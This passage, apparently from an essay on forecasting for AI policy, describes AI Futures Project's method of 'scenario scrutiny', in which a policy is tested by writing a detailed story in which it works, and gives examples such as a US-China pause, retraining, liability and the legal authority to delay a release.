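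Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the report's text, while the RAND researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised it. This fits poorly with the report's recommendation that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but it doesn't discredit the advice, much of which is ordinary contingency planning.

### Testing a policy inside one story

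A policy that makes no sense in practice can still look sound when tested with tables and signposts. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a policy by writing a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. Scenario scrutiny checks whether a particular plan would work, rather than exploring what could happen, as scenario planning does.

The team found a problem in its plan while writing the story. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but the two governments would struggle to check each other's compliance because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The team added an emergency programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and this changed which policies it considered urgent today.

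A table would probably not have revealed this, because an official could give "international pause" a score of 8 for middle arrival without noticing that the score depends on equipment nobody has ordered. The mixture's steady 6 could hide a similar problem, because if AI arrives early, the crash programme may need the people who are supposed to be building the inspectorate.

Stories can also expose a policy that addresses the wrong problem. Retraining helped workers in earlier waves of automation, but it won't help much if AI can also do the jobs they retrain for. Making companies legally liable for harm might prevent some reckless releases, but it would do little in *AI 2027*, where the pressure to keep using a suspect model comes mainly from a close Chinese rival. AI Futures Project accepts that liability could be worthwhile as part of a larger package of policies, or in a future where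 the main danger is misuse.

Another check is whether everyone in the story acts in their own interests. If a treaty works only because no government tries to cheat, the plan's author has to explain why none would. One reader objected that leaders often act on ego or whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. AI Futures Project replied that a plan may rely on a leader behaving irrationally, as long as its author argues that the leader probably will.

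Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a skilled writer can make a bad policy succeed in one carefully chosen future. Writing that future in detail may also make it seem more likely, as the experiments on imagination suggest. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and recommends checking that a policy also works in many other plausible worlds. An official could use the table or the computer to find the date at which her plan does worst, then write the story for that date.

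Another reader pointed out that every such story takes for granted who is allowed to decide. The inspection agency's plan, for example, might end with an official ordering a developer to delay a release. To write that scene, the author has to name the official and the law that authorizes the order. If no such law exists, passing one belongs near the start of the plan.
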